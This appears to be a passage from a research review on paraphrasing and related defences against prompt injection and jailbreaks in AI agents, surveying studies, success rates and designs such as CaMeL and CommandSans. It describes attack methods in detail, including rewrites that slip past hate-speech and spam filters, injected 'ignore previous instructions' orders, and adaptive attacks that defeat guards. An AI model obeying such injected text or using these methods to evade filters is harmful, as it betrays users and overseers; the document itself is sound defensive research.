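Bethany and colleagues applied the simplifier only to rewrites that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate could not rise. The count excludes any rewrite that failed at first but would have succeeded once simplified.

Some of the fall may also be due to chance rather than simplification. The attacker tried up to ten rewrites and kept the first that worked, but language models and web searches can return different results for the same text, so a few of those rewrites would probably have failed on a second run. Rerunning them without the simplifier would have shown how many, but neither version of the paper includes that test. Neither version compares simplification with plain paraphrasing either, so the case for preferring simplification rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

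None of the attacks adapted to the simplifier. An adaptive attacker would submit rewrites to the defended system and keep those that still worked after simplification. The attack could do this without being redesigned, because it already learns from verdicts alone. With ten tries per claim, the success rates would very likely be higher than those in the table's last column, though nobody has measured by how much.

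The papers also do not report accuracy on honest claims when the simplifier is on. This is a serious gap because the instruction to remove qualifiers can conflict with the instruction to preserve meaning. If the simplifier turns "The drug may lower blood pressure in some patients" into "The drug lowers blood pressure", a fact-checker could reasonably call the result false, and the author would be blamed for a claim they never made. The simplifier has no separate step to check that the facts are preserved, unlike PARSE, the document rewriter that Pai tested.

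### Hate speech, spam and fake news

Content filters often consist of a single classifier that doesn't retrieve evidence, but fluent rewriting works well against them too. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), attacks that paraphrased whole sentences got past hate-speech detectors between 79.8% and 92.0% of the time.

*From Insight to Exploit*, a November 2025 study, tested ordinary paraphrasing as a defence against rewriting attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which were used as classifiers. In the guided version of the attack, one model explains why the target flagged a text, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text, for up to eight rounds. The guided attack succeeded on 47% to 97% of samples against GPT-4o, depending on the task, and on 61% to 100% against Llama. In an unguided version, which needs less computation, the rewriting model chooses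 the changes itself.

The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the successful attacks, and the table shows how many the classifier labelled correctly afterwards. The last column is for Liu and colleagues' prompt injection, which adds instructions to the text without changing the rest.

| Task | GPT-4o, guided | GPT-4o, unguided | Llama, guided | Llama, unguided | Llama, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
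| Text-message spam | 21.57% | 40.00% | 16.39% | 21.12% | 54.05% |
| Other spam | 25.19% | 26.98% | 18.68% | 14.29% | 88.50% |
| Hate speech | 2.20% | 3.53% | 1.14% | 0.00% | 8.99% |
| Toxic comments | 1.37% | 7.89% | 4.50% | 1.67% | 36.36% |
| Fake news | 10.00% | 1.89% | 1.45% | 0.00% | 55.07% |

On every task, paraphrasing stopped a larger share of the injections against Llama than of the fluent rewrites. Among the rewrites, it worked best on spam. A disguised spam message still has to get the reader to call or click, and a paraphrase can make that purpose clear again.

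Attacks on hate speech and toxicity filters often removed the hostility the filters were meant to detect. The researchers found that many rewrites were less aggressive than the originals, and in one, an insult had become a neutral word for a person. Paraphrasing cannot restore an insult that the attack has removed. The researchers add that safety-trained models tend to soften hostile text when they reword it, so a filter that paraphrased every post before classifying it might also miss abuse that nobody had tried to disguise.

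Some of the fake-news rewrites also changed the claim. For example, a statement that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company became a statement that he had supported it. Paraphrasing the rewritten version won't recover the original claim.

The fake-news rates of 0% to 10% are well below the 40% to 65% that simplification achieved in Bethany and colleagues' tests. Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriter, because the fake-news classifiers had no evidence to consult, the attacks were different, and the check on meaning was looser. A fair test would use a paraphraser and a simplifier to defend the same system against the same adversarial rewrites.

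The figures in the table come from the researchers' second paraphrasing prompt. GPT-4o answered the first prompt with only the irrelevant sentence, mentioned earlier, about its training data. In a content filter, that fault would let every post through, because the classifier would receive the same harmless sentence whatever the post contained.

The study used only harmful samples, so it can't show how often paraphrasing makes a filter block an innocent message.

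## When rewriting helps the attacker

A paraphraser can also make an attack more likely to succeed. This happens when a text's success rate after paraphrasing, $d(x)$, is higher than its rate without the defence, $s(x)$. Several studies report higher attack success with a paraphraser, but most of the increases are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest evidence that paraphrasing can harm a defence comes from a related task, detecting AI-written text.

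### Counting gains and losses separately

An overall success rate can hide large changes, because attacks that stop working after paraphrasing cancel out attacks that start working. To see both, researchers have to run the same attacks with and without the paraphraser and sort them into four groups by whether each attack worked in each condition. The table shows invented results for 200 attacks.

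| | Succeeds after paraphrasing | Fails after paraphrasing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the defence | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Fails without the defence | 26 | 114 | 140 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

The success rate falls only from 30% to 29%, but the outcome changes for 54 attacks. Paraphrasing would have produced the same two rates if it had stopped two attacks and helped none. McNemar's test, which Pai used on real documents, would compare the 28 attacks that stopped working with the 26 that started working and show no sign of an overall effect. The test can't show whether paraphrasing made any particular attack stronger.

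The 26 gains don't show that either. Models choose their words partly at random, so an attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next with exactly the same text. If an attack succeeds with probability $s$ on each run, the chance that it fails first and then succeeds is

$$(1-s)\,s$$

If all 200 attacks had a 30% chance of success, running them twice with no paraphraser would produce about 42 gains, more than the 26 in the table. If 60 of them always succeeded and the rest never did, a second run would produce no gains. Real attacks fall between these cases, so a fair test needs a control in which the same attacks run twice without the defence. Running each attack many times in both conditions is better, because it gives an estimate of $s(x)$ and $d(x)$ for every text.

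Published studies seldom report all four counts. Jain and colleagues found no failed attack on Vicuna that succeeded after paraphrasing. On Pai's real documents, at least six failed attacks must have succeeded after paraphrasing. A count of zero is easy to interpret without a control, but six in 122 single runs could be due to chance alone.

Some studies can't detect gains for the attacker. *From Insight to Exploit* paraphrased only attacks that had already worked, so the second row of the table is empty. Other studies change the text between conditions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, for example, optimised a new planted text against paraphrases.

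### Studies in which attack success rose

The best evidence that defensive paraphrasing can strengthen an attack comes from poisoned documents. In Chen and colleagues' biomedical tests, the Corpus Poisoning attack succeeded about a fifth more often when the system paraphrased the documents it retrieved (p < 0.01).

*Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026) reports that paraphrasing raised the success rate of a fluent, multi-turn jailbreak against the model GLM-4.7 from 70.0% to 76.8%. In the same test, the rate was 70.5% with a perplexity filter that blocked nothing, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. If the test used 400 requests, which would fit the percentages, chance alone would produce a 6.8-point gap about 3% of the time. This is moderate evidence that paraphrasing helped the attacker, but it covers only one attack on one model.

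Pratap and colleagues' other results make the increases they found with semantic smoothing harder to trust. They tested five defences against single prompts on six models, and in 11 of the 30 combinations the attacks succeeded more often than on the undefended model. Two of those 11 involved a perplexity filter that never flagged anything, so it can't have caused any change. The attack success rate on Gemma 4 was 5% with the filter and 0% without it, and on Phi-4 it was 11% with the filter and 24% without it. Something else, such as variation between runs or in the judge's verdicts, must have produced the 13-point difference on Phi-4, which is larger than the eight-point increase with semantic smoothing on the same model.

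Phi-4 also showed the largest increase in the study, from 24% to 38%, with SmoothLLM, a defence that doesn't paraphrase. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt, swaps random characters in each and takes a vote on the answers. Random typos are unlikely to have improved the attacker's argument, so a rise after paraphrasing doesn't prove that the new wording was more persuasive.

A third defence, which hides 30% of the tokens and has the target model fill the gaps, is closer to paraphrasing. With it, the rate rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4 but fell from 56% to 28% on Granite 4.1.

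Larger comparisons also show isolated rises, such as for GPT-4o among the 13 models in *Agent Security Bench* and for two of the five models in *INFUSE*. When most models improve and a few get slightly worse, chance could plausibly explain the exceptions.

### Six ways it could happen

The kettle review from the first section can illustrate six ways rewriting might help an attacker. The rival manufacturer again wants a shopping assistant to warn buyers against the kettle.

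1. The paraphraser replaces weak or garbled wording with something clearer or more authoritative. A muddled remark about a recall becomes a firm statement that the maker recalled the kettle.
2. Paraphrasing removes warning signs. The review contained a stock phrase from known attacks, and a filter would have caught it in the original.
3. Paraphrasing destroys a signal that the defender was using. The shop rejects machine-written reviews, but its detector can no longer tell them from human ones.
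4. The paraphraser obeys the review. It reads an order to write a recall notice and writes one.
5. The paraphraser drops a fact or hedge that contradicted the attack, such as a remark that the kettle was still on sale last week.
6. The paraphrase is in a language model's style, and a model that ranks the reviews favours that style.

### Clearer claims and blunter requests

The paraphraser probably removed the odd tokens that had helped the Corpus Poisoning document get retrieved, and left a cleaner version of the false claim. If so, the rise for that attack fits the first mechanism. One could check this by giving the target model the same false claim without the tokens and seeing whether the attack succeeds as often as it does with the paraphrased version.

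Removing noise weakens many jailbreaks because it leaves a plain harmful request, which, as Shi and colleagues note, a safety-trained model will probably refuse. A false medical claim contains no harmful request to refuse, so removing the noise only makes the claim easier to believe.

A model is also more likely to answer a paraphrased jailbreak when the request is worded less explicitly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on 647 requests, each worded at three levels of explicitness. The model answered at least once in eight tries for 52.6% of requests in the least explicit wording, 11.0% in the middle one and 1.9% in the most explicit. For the requests as originally written, the figure was 9.3%.

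The indirect versions still drew harmful answers. The model refused 344 requests in their bluntest form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two separate graders both judged at least one answer harmful. The graders compared each answer with the original request, not with the softened wording.

The grammatical form of a request also affects whether a model refuses it. In *Mood Matters* (2026), models refused all harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements, the highest rates for any grammatical form. They also refused harmless requests most often in these two forms (25% and 30%), which suggests that they respond partly to the form. A paraphraser that turned a command into a conditional question might therefore make a refusal less likely. But meaning still matters a great deal. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal response to grammatical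 form, it complied with harmful requests in only 8% of cases.

Neither study used a defensive paraphraser, and it is uncertain whether one would make a request more or less explicit. In two examples from Jain and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo made the request more explicit, adding "illegally" to one about stealing data and "deliberately" to one about crashing a car. Vicuna refused both. *From Insight to Exploit* reports that safety-trained models often soften hate speech when they paraphrase it. Either tendency could dominate, depending on the paraphraser and its instructions.

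### Warning signs that disappear

Rewording easily defeats a filter that looks for particular phrases. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested a filter that used eight patterns from well-known attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack templates. The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 for attempts to extract the system prompt. Paraphrasing did not affect limits on the number and size of requests, which don't depend on wording.

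In that test, the attacker instructed the paraphraser to keep the attack's purpose and avoid the words that would trigger a filter. A defensive paraphraser has no such instructions, but it would still replace some of the same phrases. Nobody appears to have measured how many attacks would then get past a filter placed after it.

In *From Insight to Exploit*, a simple detector built on Llama-3-70B caught every successful prompt injection against that model and wrongly flagged no clean text. Paraphrasing the same injections stopped between 9% and 89% of them, depending on the task. The detector read the original text, which contained all the evidence it needed. Paraphrasing first could remove some of that evidence, but the test doesn't show whether the detector would still have recognised the attacks after rewording. There is no comparable test of whether people overlook attacks after a paraphraser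 has cleaned up the wording.

### Paraphrasing before AI-text detection

The third mechanism has the best controlled evidence. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence for detectors of machine-written text. A cheat can adjust an essay until it gets past a detector, but can't control how someone else's paraphraser will reword it. So they paraphrased each document five times and ran the detector on the paraphrases.

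The experiment used 100 human-written documents, 100 machine-written ones, and an attacker's paraphrases of the machine-written ones. The main detector was Fast-DetectGPT, which estimates how much less likely a text becomes when a few of its words change. The score is usually higher for machine-written text.

The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

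| Machine-written text | AUROC without the defence | AUROC with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Already paraphrased by the attacker | 0.96 | 0.77 |

On clean text, the detector misranked about 5 pairs in 100 before the defence and 19 afterwards. The defender's paraphrasing therefore harmed detection more than the attacker's, which had not reduced AUROC at all. The AUROC of a simpler detector, based on how probable the text is, fell from 0.86 to 0.63.

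The loss occurred because paraphrasing brought the average scores of machine and human text closer together. Before paraphrasing, machine text averaged 4.56 and human text -0.24, a gap of 4.80. Afterwards, the averages were -0.50 and -1.68, a gap of 1.18. The detector relies on traces of authorship in the wording, and the paraphraser replaced most of that wording with its own. Shill and Nandi contrast this with a 2025 study by Rivera Soto and colleagues, who trained a model to undo paraphrasing and gained 22% in AUROC.

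Paraphrasing every submission can also make a detector with a fixed threshold flag more human writing. In a larger test, Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of clean human documents. After a paraphrasing model called DIPPER reworded the human documents, the detector Binoculars flagged 14% of them. A defender could choose a new threshold, but that wouldn't restore the evidence of authorship that paraphrasing removed.

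These results concern a detector, not a model that an attacker is trying to steer. They apply to agents only where the defence also depends on wording, such as when a system checks a document for signs that an attacker generated it automatically.

### Obedience, omissions and a model's own style

Attacks by Kim and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues showed that paraphrasers sometimes follow instructions in the text they are supposed to reword. In both cases the defence failed because the target model received the attacker's text intact. The attack would become stronger than it was without a defence only if the paraphraser wrote a better attack than the attacker had, or if the target model were more likely to follow paraphrased text than the original. There is no direct evidence that either happens.

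Whether the paraphraser obeys injected instructions also depends on which model is used. Pai's synthetic-document study included ordinary injections, which told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, as well as camouflaged attacks. With no defence, the ordinary injections succeeded in 38.9% of trials on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 21.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. After paraphrasing by Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates fell to 0% and 3.3%. Haiku had never followed these injections as the agent, so unsurprisingly it seldom passed them on as the paraphraser. A paraphraser that is easier to manipulate than the target model would be a worse choice.

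There is good evidence that paraphrasers omit facts, but nobody has shown that an attack succeeded because of an omission. In Pai's example of a company filing, the paraphrase left out how much of a rise in sales came from acquisitions. If a planted passage had claimed that acquisitions accounted for nearly all the growth, an agent could have refuted that claim using the original filing but not the paraphrase.

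To test for this, researchers could put the missing facts back into the paraphrase and see whether the attack stopped working. PARSE, Pai's paraphraser that keeps a list of facts, let through fewer attacks than plain paraphrasing, but it also heavily rewords suspicious sentences, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The effect of dropping hedges is also untested, although Bethany and colleagues told their simplifier to remove ambiguous qualifiers.

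The last mechanism, self-preference, is a model judge's tendency to favour text that it or a similar model wrote. Self-preference could explain why ordinary paraphrases of abstracts scored slightly above the originals in Kaneko's study of model reviewers, but so could clearer writing. A comparison with equally clear paraphrases by people would help separate the two explanations.

If self-preference is the cause, a system that paraphrased only suspicious papers could raise their scores relative to the honest ones. Paraphrasing every paper would mostly avoid that, since they would all receive the same advantage.

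Self-preference might also distort measurements of how well a defence works. In Pai's study of real documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plain paraphrases, acted as the agent and judged the results. Pai says that the direction of any resulting bias is unknown and that only repeating the study with other models could rule it out.

### Attacks that get weaker

In most tests, paraphrasing leaves average attack success the same or lowers it. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) studied prompts that give the target model a character to play, which makes it less likely to refuse. On one set of harmful requests, such prompts cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 99.2% to 0.8%. After GPT-4o paraphrased the persona, the rate rose to 26.7%. Across two models and two sets of requests, paraphrasing removed roughly a quarter of the persona's effect.

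*Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) reports larger drops in attack success for jailbreaks that disguise a request, again with GPT-4o as the paraphraser. The success rate fell from 70.76% to 48.65% on Claude 3.5 and from 72.88% to 44.42% on Llama 3. Neither set of results shows whether some failed attacks began to succeed, but the attacks that stopped working must have outnumbered any that started working.

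Rewording can weaken an attack even when the attacker does it. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a guard system that compares prompts first with known jailbreaks and then with summaries of attack methods. They told GPT-4o-mini to replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms while preserving each jailbreak's purpose. They repeated this for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt differed enough from the known jailbreaks to pass the first check.

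| | Original prompts | After synonym substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the guard's input checks | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Passed and succeeded on the target model | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The fall from 4.9% to 1.4% combines the effects of synonyms on the guard and on the target model, because a prompt counted only if it got past the guard and then succeeded against the target model. In proportional terms, the guard's checks accounted for more than half of the fall, and the target model accounted for the rest. About 71% of the original prompts that reached the target model succeeded, compared with 20 of the 48 reworded ones (42%).

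The two groups contain different prompts, so some of the difference may come from which prompts got through. Chang and colleagues suggest that making a prompt look less like known jailbreaks also removes some of what makes it work. The target was ChatGLM3-6B, an old model with weak safety training, so the result may not hold for newer models.

Synonyms helped the attacker much more in Shill and Nandi's tests of AI-text detection. Replacing about a fifth of the words cut the share of machine-written documents that Binoculars detected from 74% to 30%, but it barely affected two detectors trained on labelled examples. Binoculars relies on how predictable the words are, and unusual synonyms make a text less predictable without changing its meaning much. Rewording a jailbreak successfully is harder, because the new version must still get the target model to answer.

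## What follows for the design and testing of agent systems

A paraphraser changes what an agent reads but doesn't limit what the agent can do afterwards. Many attacks survive rewording, so something later in the system has to stop them. Designers have to decide how to use a paraphraser without disrupting legitimate tasks, and how to limit the harm when hostile text still reaches the agent.

### What to reword, and with which model

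Paraphrasing suits prose from strangers when the user needs only the gist, as with product reviews, forum posts and the sales talk in tool descriptions. It is a bad idea where the exact text matters, as in code, figures, contracts, quotations, dosages, and postal, e-mail or bank details. One wrong digit can send a payment to the wrong account, and changing "may" to "shall" in a contract creates an obligation.

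Many documents mix text that can be reworded with details that must stay exact, such as numbers and addresses. Ordinary software can replace these details with placeholders before the paraphraser runs and restore them afterwards, which prevents accidental changes. The system should also keep the original document for detectors and for anyone who needs to check a disputed detail.

A separate model is usually a better paraphraser than the agent's own model, because an attacker then has to defeat both. But it matters more that the paraphraser resists instructions in the text than that it is separate from the agent, and no one has cleanly measured how much the separation adds.

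The paraphraser should have no tools, because an attacker may get it to follow instructions in the text it is rewording. Without tools, it can only write a bad paraphrase. It should have no access to private data either, since its output goes to an agent that has tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case in which a model without tools drafts a reply. An injection gets the model to quote the user's private notes in the draft, and the agent then sends the draft.

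A paraphrase of untrusted text is still untrusted. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that security software can't follow an attacker's data through an agent by matching words, because models reword and summarise what they read. A system with a paraphraser therefore has to record where each paraphrase came from. Otherwise later steps may treat the attacker's claim as the system's own.

### Named fields instead of prose

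Often the agent doesn't need prose at all. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, divide the work between two models. One reads the untrusted text but can't act. The other acts, but receives only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a sentence, so none can carry a command. (The designers also cap the number of values, since a long enough series could encode a message.)

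In one shopping agent, a reading model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The acting model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. Injections never succeeded against this agent, or against similar designs for scheduling meetings and fixing software bugs.

Field extraction is safer than free rewriting when the designer can list in advance every value that a decision needs. It is less useful for a customer's complaint, where the agent has to understand what went wrong, and adding a free-text "notes" field would again let commands reach the agent. Field extraction also doesn't protect against false information, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their threat model. For example, a thief's account number would still pass through a number field.

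### Limits on what untrusted data can trigger

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a general rule: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that tries to enforce such limits in software. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, CaMeL works like this:

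1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call and how data passes between them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools and can't send instructions back to the planner.
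4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags and allows or refuses the call.

The first three steps prevent an injection from adding a tool call, but it can still change a value in a call that the program already contains, such as the recipient of an e-mail. The tags are meant to prevent that. *SPA* (2026) divides rules of this kind into confidentiality rules, which keep secrets away from people who shouldn't have them, and integrity rules, which keep unreliable data out of actions that need reliable data.

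Tags allow finer control than a list of permitted tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent is allowed to send e-mail, an injection can make it put private data in a plausible message. A policy that checks tags can block that message because of the data in it and still allow others.

An integrity rule can stop false bank details without detecting that they are false, because the rule depends only on where the details came from. But somebody has to write a correct policy for each tool. The rules also do little when the user only wants an answer, such as a summary of a fraudulent report, because there may be no harmful tool call to refuse.

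CaMeL can make an agent much less useful. In the *AutoDojo* tests, it was the most effective of ten defences, but on four of five models it also reduced performance on legitimate tasks the most. A fixed program is a particular handicap when the agent can't know its steps in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks of this kind, each containing a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a login instruction on a checkout page. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a defence and none with CaMeL. The three other models in the main comparison also completed none with CaMeL. No attack succeeded either, but that security is of little use if the agent can't complete the tasks. This problem was hard to see in the older AgentDojo benchmark, because only six of its 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan.

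Tags also spread, because once an agent has combined one restricted value with the rest of its working memory, a cautious system has to restrict everything the agent produces from then on. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in thousands of abstract tasks. Confining sensitive tools to particular agents and letting agents communicate directly both reduced the spread, but neither eliminated it.

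An agent system eventually needs a way to approve data for use. A paraphraser can't do this, because rewording a claim doesn't make its source more reliable. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool's output before it enters the agent's memory, so that one suspicious result doesn't block all later work. Utility in its benchmarks was between 64.2% and 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with the defence on.

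### Deleting commands, asking the user and checking the facts

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) deletes only the instructions addressed to an AI system from a tool's output and leaves the rest unchanged. It uses a small classifier trained to label each token as part of such an instruction or not. Because the classifier can only assign labels, an attacker can't make it write something else, as can happen with a paraphraser.

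On AgentDojo, the improved version of CommandSans cut attack success from 34.67% to 3.48% on GPT-4o and from 16.02% to 0.84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without attacks, task completion rose from 69.07% to 77.32% on GPT-4o and fell from 79.38% to 74.23% on Gemini. Results were weaker on another benchmark, BIPIA, where attack success fell from 57.1% to 26.5% overall. For questions about code, it fell only from 35.5% to 33.0%, because deleting the instruction left the malicious code in place.

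People who tried to beat the first version of CommandSans found two methods that worked. One was to break up words with punctuation, which the improved version resists. The other was to present the order as a third party's compliance rule, which Das and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of the method. CommandSans also isn't meant to remove instructions to people. One of its training examples is an e-mail that asks the recipient to pay into the sender's bank account, and the labels don't mark that request for removal. A false bank detail would also be left in place. Pai notes that CommandSans's performance against camouflaged professional prose is unknown.

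Asking the user to confirm a payment or deletion can stop both planted instructions and false details, if the user notices the problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, although they don't measure how often. Agents can also ask too often. Li and colleagues had to tell theirs not to seek confirmation because the agents kept stopping in the middle of tasks.

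Confirmation requests should therefore be rare and specific. "Pay €1,840 to an account you have never used, with details taken from today's e-mail?" gives the user a reason to stop, while "Pay the printer's invoice?" gives them nothing to check. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should write the request from the pending tool call, since an agent misled by a false e-mail may describe the payment as routine.

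A system needs independent evidence to find out whether a claim is true. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) tested 19 models on 60 documents that could mislead without a planted instruction, on subjects such as charities, health and investment. The models had to decide whether to include each document in a summary for the user, and on average they included 88%. Adding a sentence that refuted the document reduced this to 39%, adding a critical note about its source reduced it to 15%, and adding both reduced it to 5%.

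These figures show only how well models use correct warnings, because Schlichtkrull prepared the warnings for the test. Automated fact-checkers get only 60% to 65% of real claims right. Because all the documents were misleading, the test also can't show how often a mistaken warning would make a model reject an honest document. Checking takes extra searches and model calls, and an attacker may plant false evidence where the checker looks. Schlichtkrull still advises caution about letting agents make payments. A company can check claims about its own suppliers or orders more cheaply and reliably in its records than by searching the web.

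### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm has an agent that reads supplier e-mails and can pay invoices. The user asks it to pay this month's bill from the firm's printer. The firm has a purchase order for €1,840, and the printer's account number is in its supplier register. An attacker sends one of three e-mails, each with a plausible invoice:

- One ends in a meaningless suffix that makes the agent send the firm's bank statements to the attacker.
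- Another asks in plain English for an extra €4,000, payable to a second account.
- The last states that the printer has changed banks and gives the attacker's account number.

A paraphraser will probably drop the suffix, but it might turn the gibberish into a readable request, as Vicuna often did in Ji and colleagues' tests, or copy it because the attacker designed it to be copied.

Paraphrasing will probably preserve the request for €4,000. A paraphraser told to report orders instead of repeating them might write that the sender requests a further payment. That may help, but this agent's job is to pay suppliers who request money, so even a neutral report could lead it to pay.

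The false bank detail will also survive paraphrasing. The paraphraser has to preserve account numbers because honest suppliers do change banks. If it altered them, it would stop this theft only by accident, and would also misdirect payments to honest suppliers.

Suppose the firm also limits the agent's actions. The planning model, which receives only the user's request, writes a program with a single payment to the printer. The program takes the account number from the supplier register, and a policy blocks any payment above the purchase order amount. A second model reads the e-mail only to extract the invoice number and the amount.

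If the suffix reaches that second model, it can corrupt those two fields, but the program has no step that sends bank statements to anyone, and the planted instruction can't add a payment. At worst it changes the amount, and the printer, not the attacker, receives up to €1,840.

Whether the false bank detail diverts the payment depends on where the program gets the account number. *AutoDojo* includes a request to pay the bill in a particular file, which itself contains the payee and amount. An agent that takes the account number from such a file can follow its plan perfectly and still pay a thief. In this example the number comes from the register, so the money goes to the printer's old account. Before anyone changes the register, a member of staff should call the printer on a number already on file. This protection delays the payment if the change is genuine.

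With these limits in place, the paraphraser adds little protection for payments. It could still reduce the effect of hostile text on a summary of the e-mail, as long as the system does not paraphrase the invoice number and amount.

A defence called ROPE applies a similar rule, accepting a sensitive value only if it can be traced to the user. In the *AutoDojo* tests, attacks succeeded against it at most 11% of the time in every category of task, and utility fell by at most seven percentage points. Without any defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the whole choice of action to outside content, and at most 63.9% of the time when the user specified the action. Users can therefore gain some protection with little effort by making more precise requests, though they can then delegate less of the work.

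### What strong attackers do to defences

A good score against static attacks can be weak evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues showed this in October 2025 by attacking 12 defences, none of them a paraphraser. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 participants. Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

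Attack success against spotlighting and sandwiching rose from as little as 1% with static attacks to more than 95% with an automated search. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a request to summarise the tool outputs, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with that knowledge. On a selected subset of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time and human attackers succeeded every time, but the human figure pools the efforts of many people and doesn't describe a typical individual.

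Defences that restrict actions have resisted attacks better in 2026, at least against a less powerful attacker. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared defences for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo and on *AgentDyn*'s open-ended tasks, using *AutoDojo* to generate adaptive attacks. The utility figures in the table are for tasks without an attack.

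| Defence | AgentDojo utility | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| DataFilter, which strips instructions | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 31.8% |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Progent, which restricts tools | 62.0% | 7.9% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
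| DRIFT, which checks actions against a plan | 49.1% | 2.5% | 6.1% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| CAD, which removes suspicious sentences | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |

CAD judges each sentence by how well it fits the user's request and the surrounding text, and adds almost nothing to the running time. It had the best balance on the open-ended tasks, but two of CAD's three authors also helped create *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be welcome. Training CAD on paraphrased injections lowered attack success further, but usually reduced utility somewhat. A paraphraser can therefore help build a defence even if it never processes live text.

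Stronger attacks could succeed more often than the adaptive figures show. *AutoDojo* revises each attack for only six rounds, and its only feedback is whether the attack succeeded. Its attacks succeeded against PIGuard 26.7% of the time, compared with 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, whose search also received the classifier's confidence scores. The two sets of tests used different agents, so the stronger attack doesn't account for the whole gap.

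### A sound test for a paraphrase defence

A test of a paraphraser should meet these conditions:

1. The attackers know about the paraphraser and can revise their text against the whole system. They should include people as well as programs, and the programs should try fluent attacks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that TAP, which writes readable text, succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. A test that used only GCG would flatter a paraphraser twice, since its noisy strings are also the easiest to remove.
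2. The main result is the success rate of the attacker's best method, compared with the best result of an equally thorough search against the undefended system.
3. Each attack runs with and without the paraphraser, and the researchers publish all four counts from the two-by-two table, along with the results of a second undefended run.
4. The documents are real ones from the agent's intended field, with their usual length, figures and awkward wording.
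5. Honest inputs get as much attention as attacks. Some should contain helpful instructions, and some should require an exact figure or address from the original. Otherwise a defence that ignores every instruction or loses every number could still score well.
6. Several paraphrasers and prompts take part, including the agent's own model, so that the result isn't specific to one combination.
7. Each case runs many times. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in about 5% of attempts, but Hofer and colleagues report at least one success in four attempts for 30% of cases. (Four attempts at exactly 5% could give at most 20%, so the two figures can't come from exactly the same count.) Even 100 independent runs without a success are compatible with a true rate of about 3%.
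8. Success depends on what the agent did, such as whether money left the account. Where only a model can judge the outcome, people should check a sample, because Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool automated judges as well.
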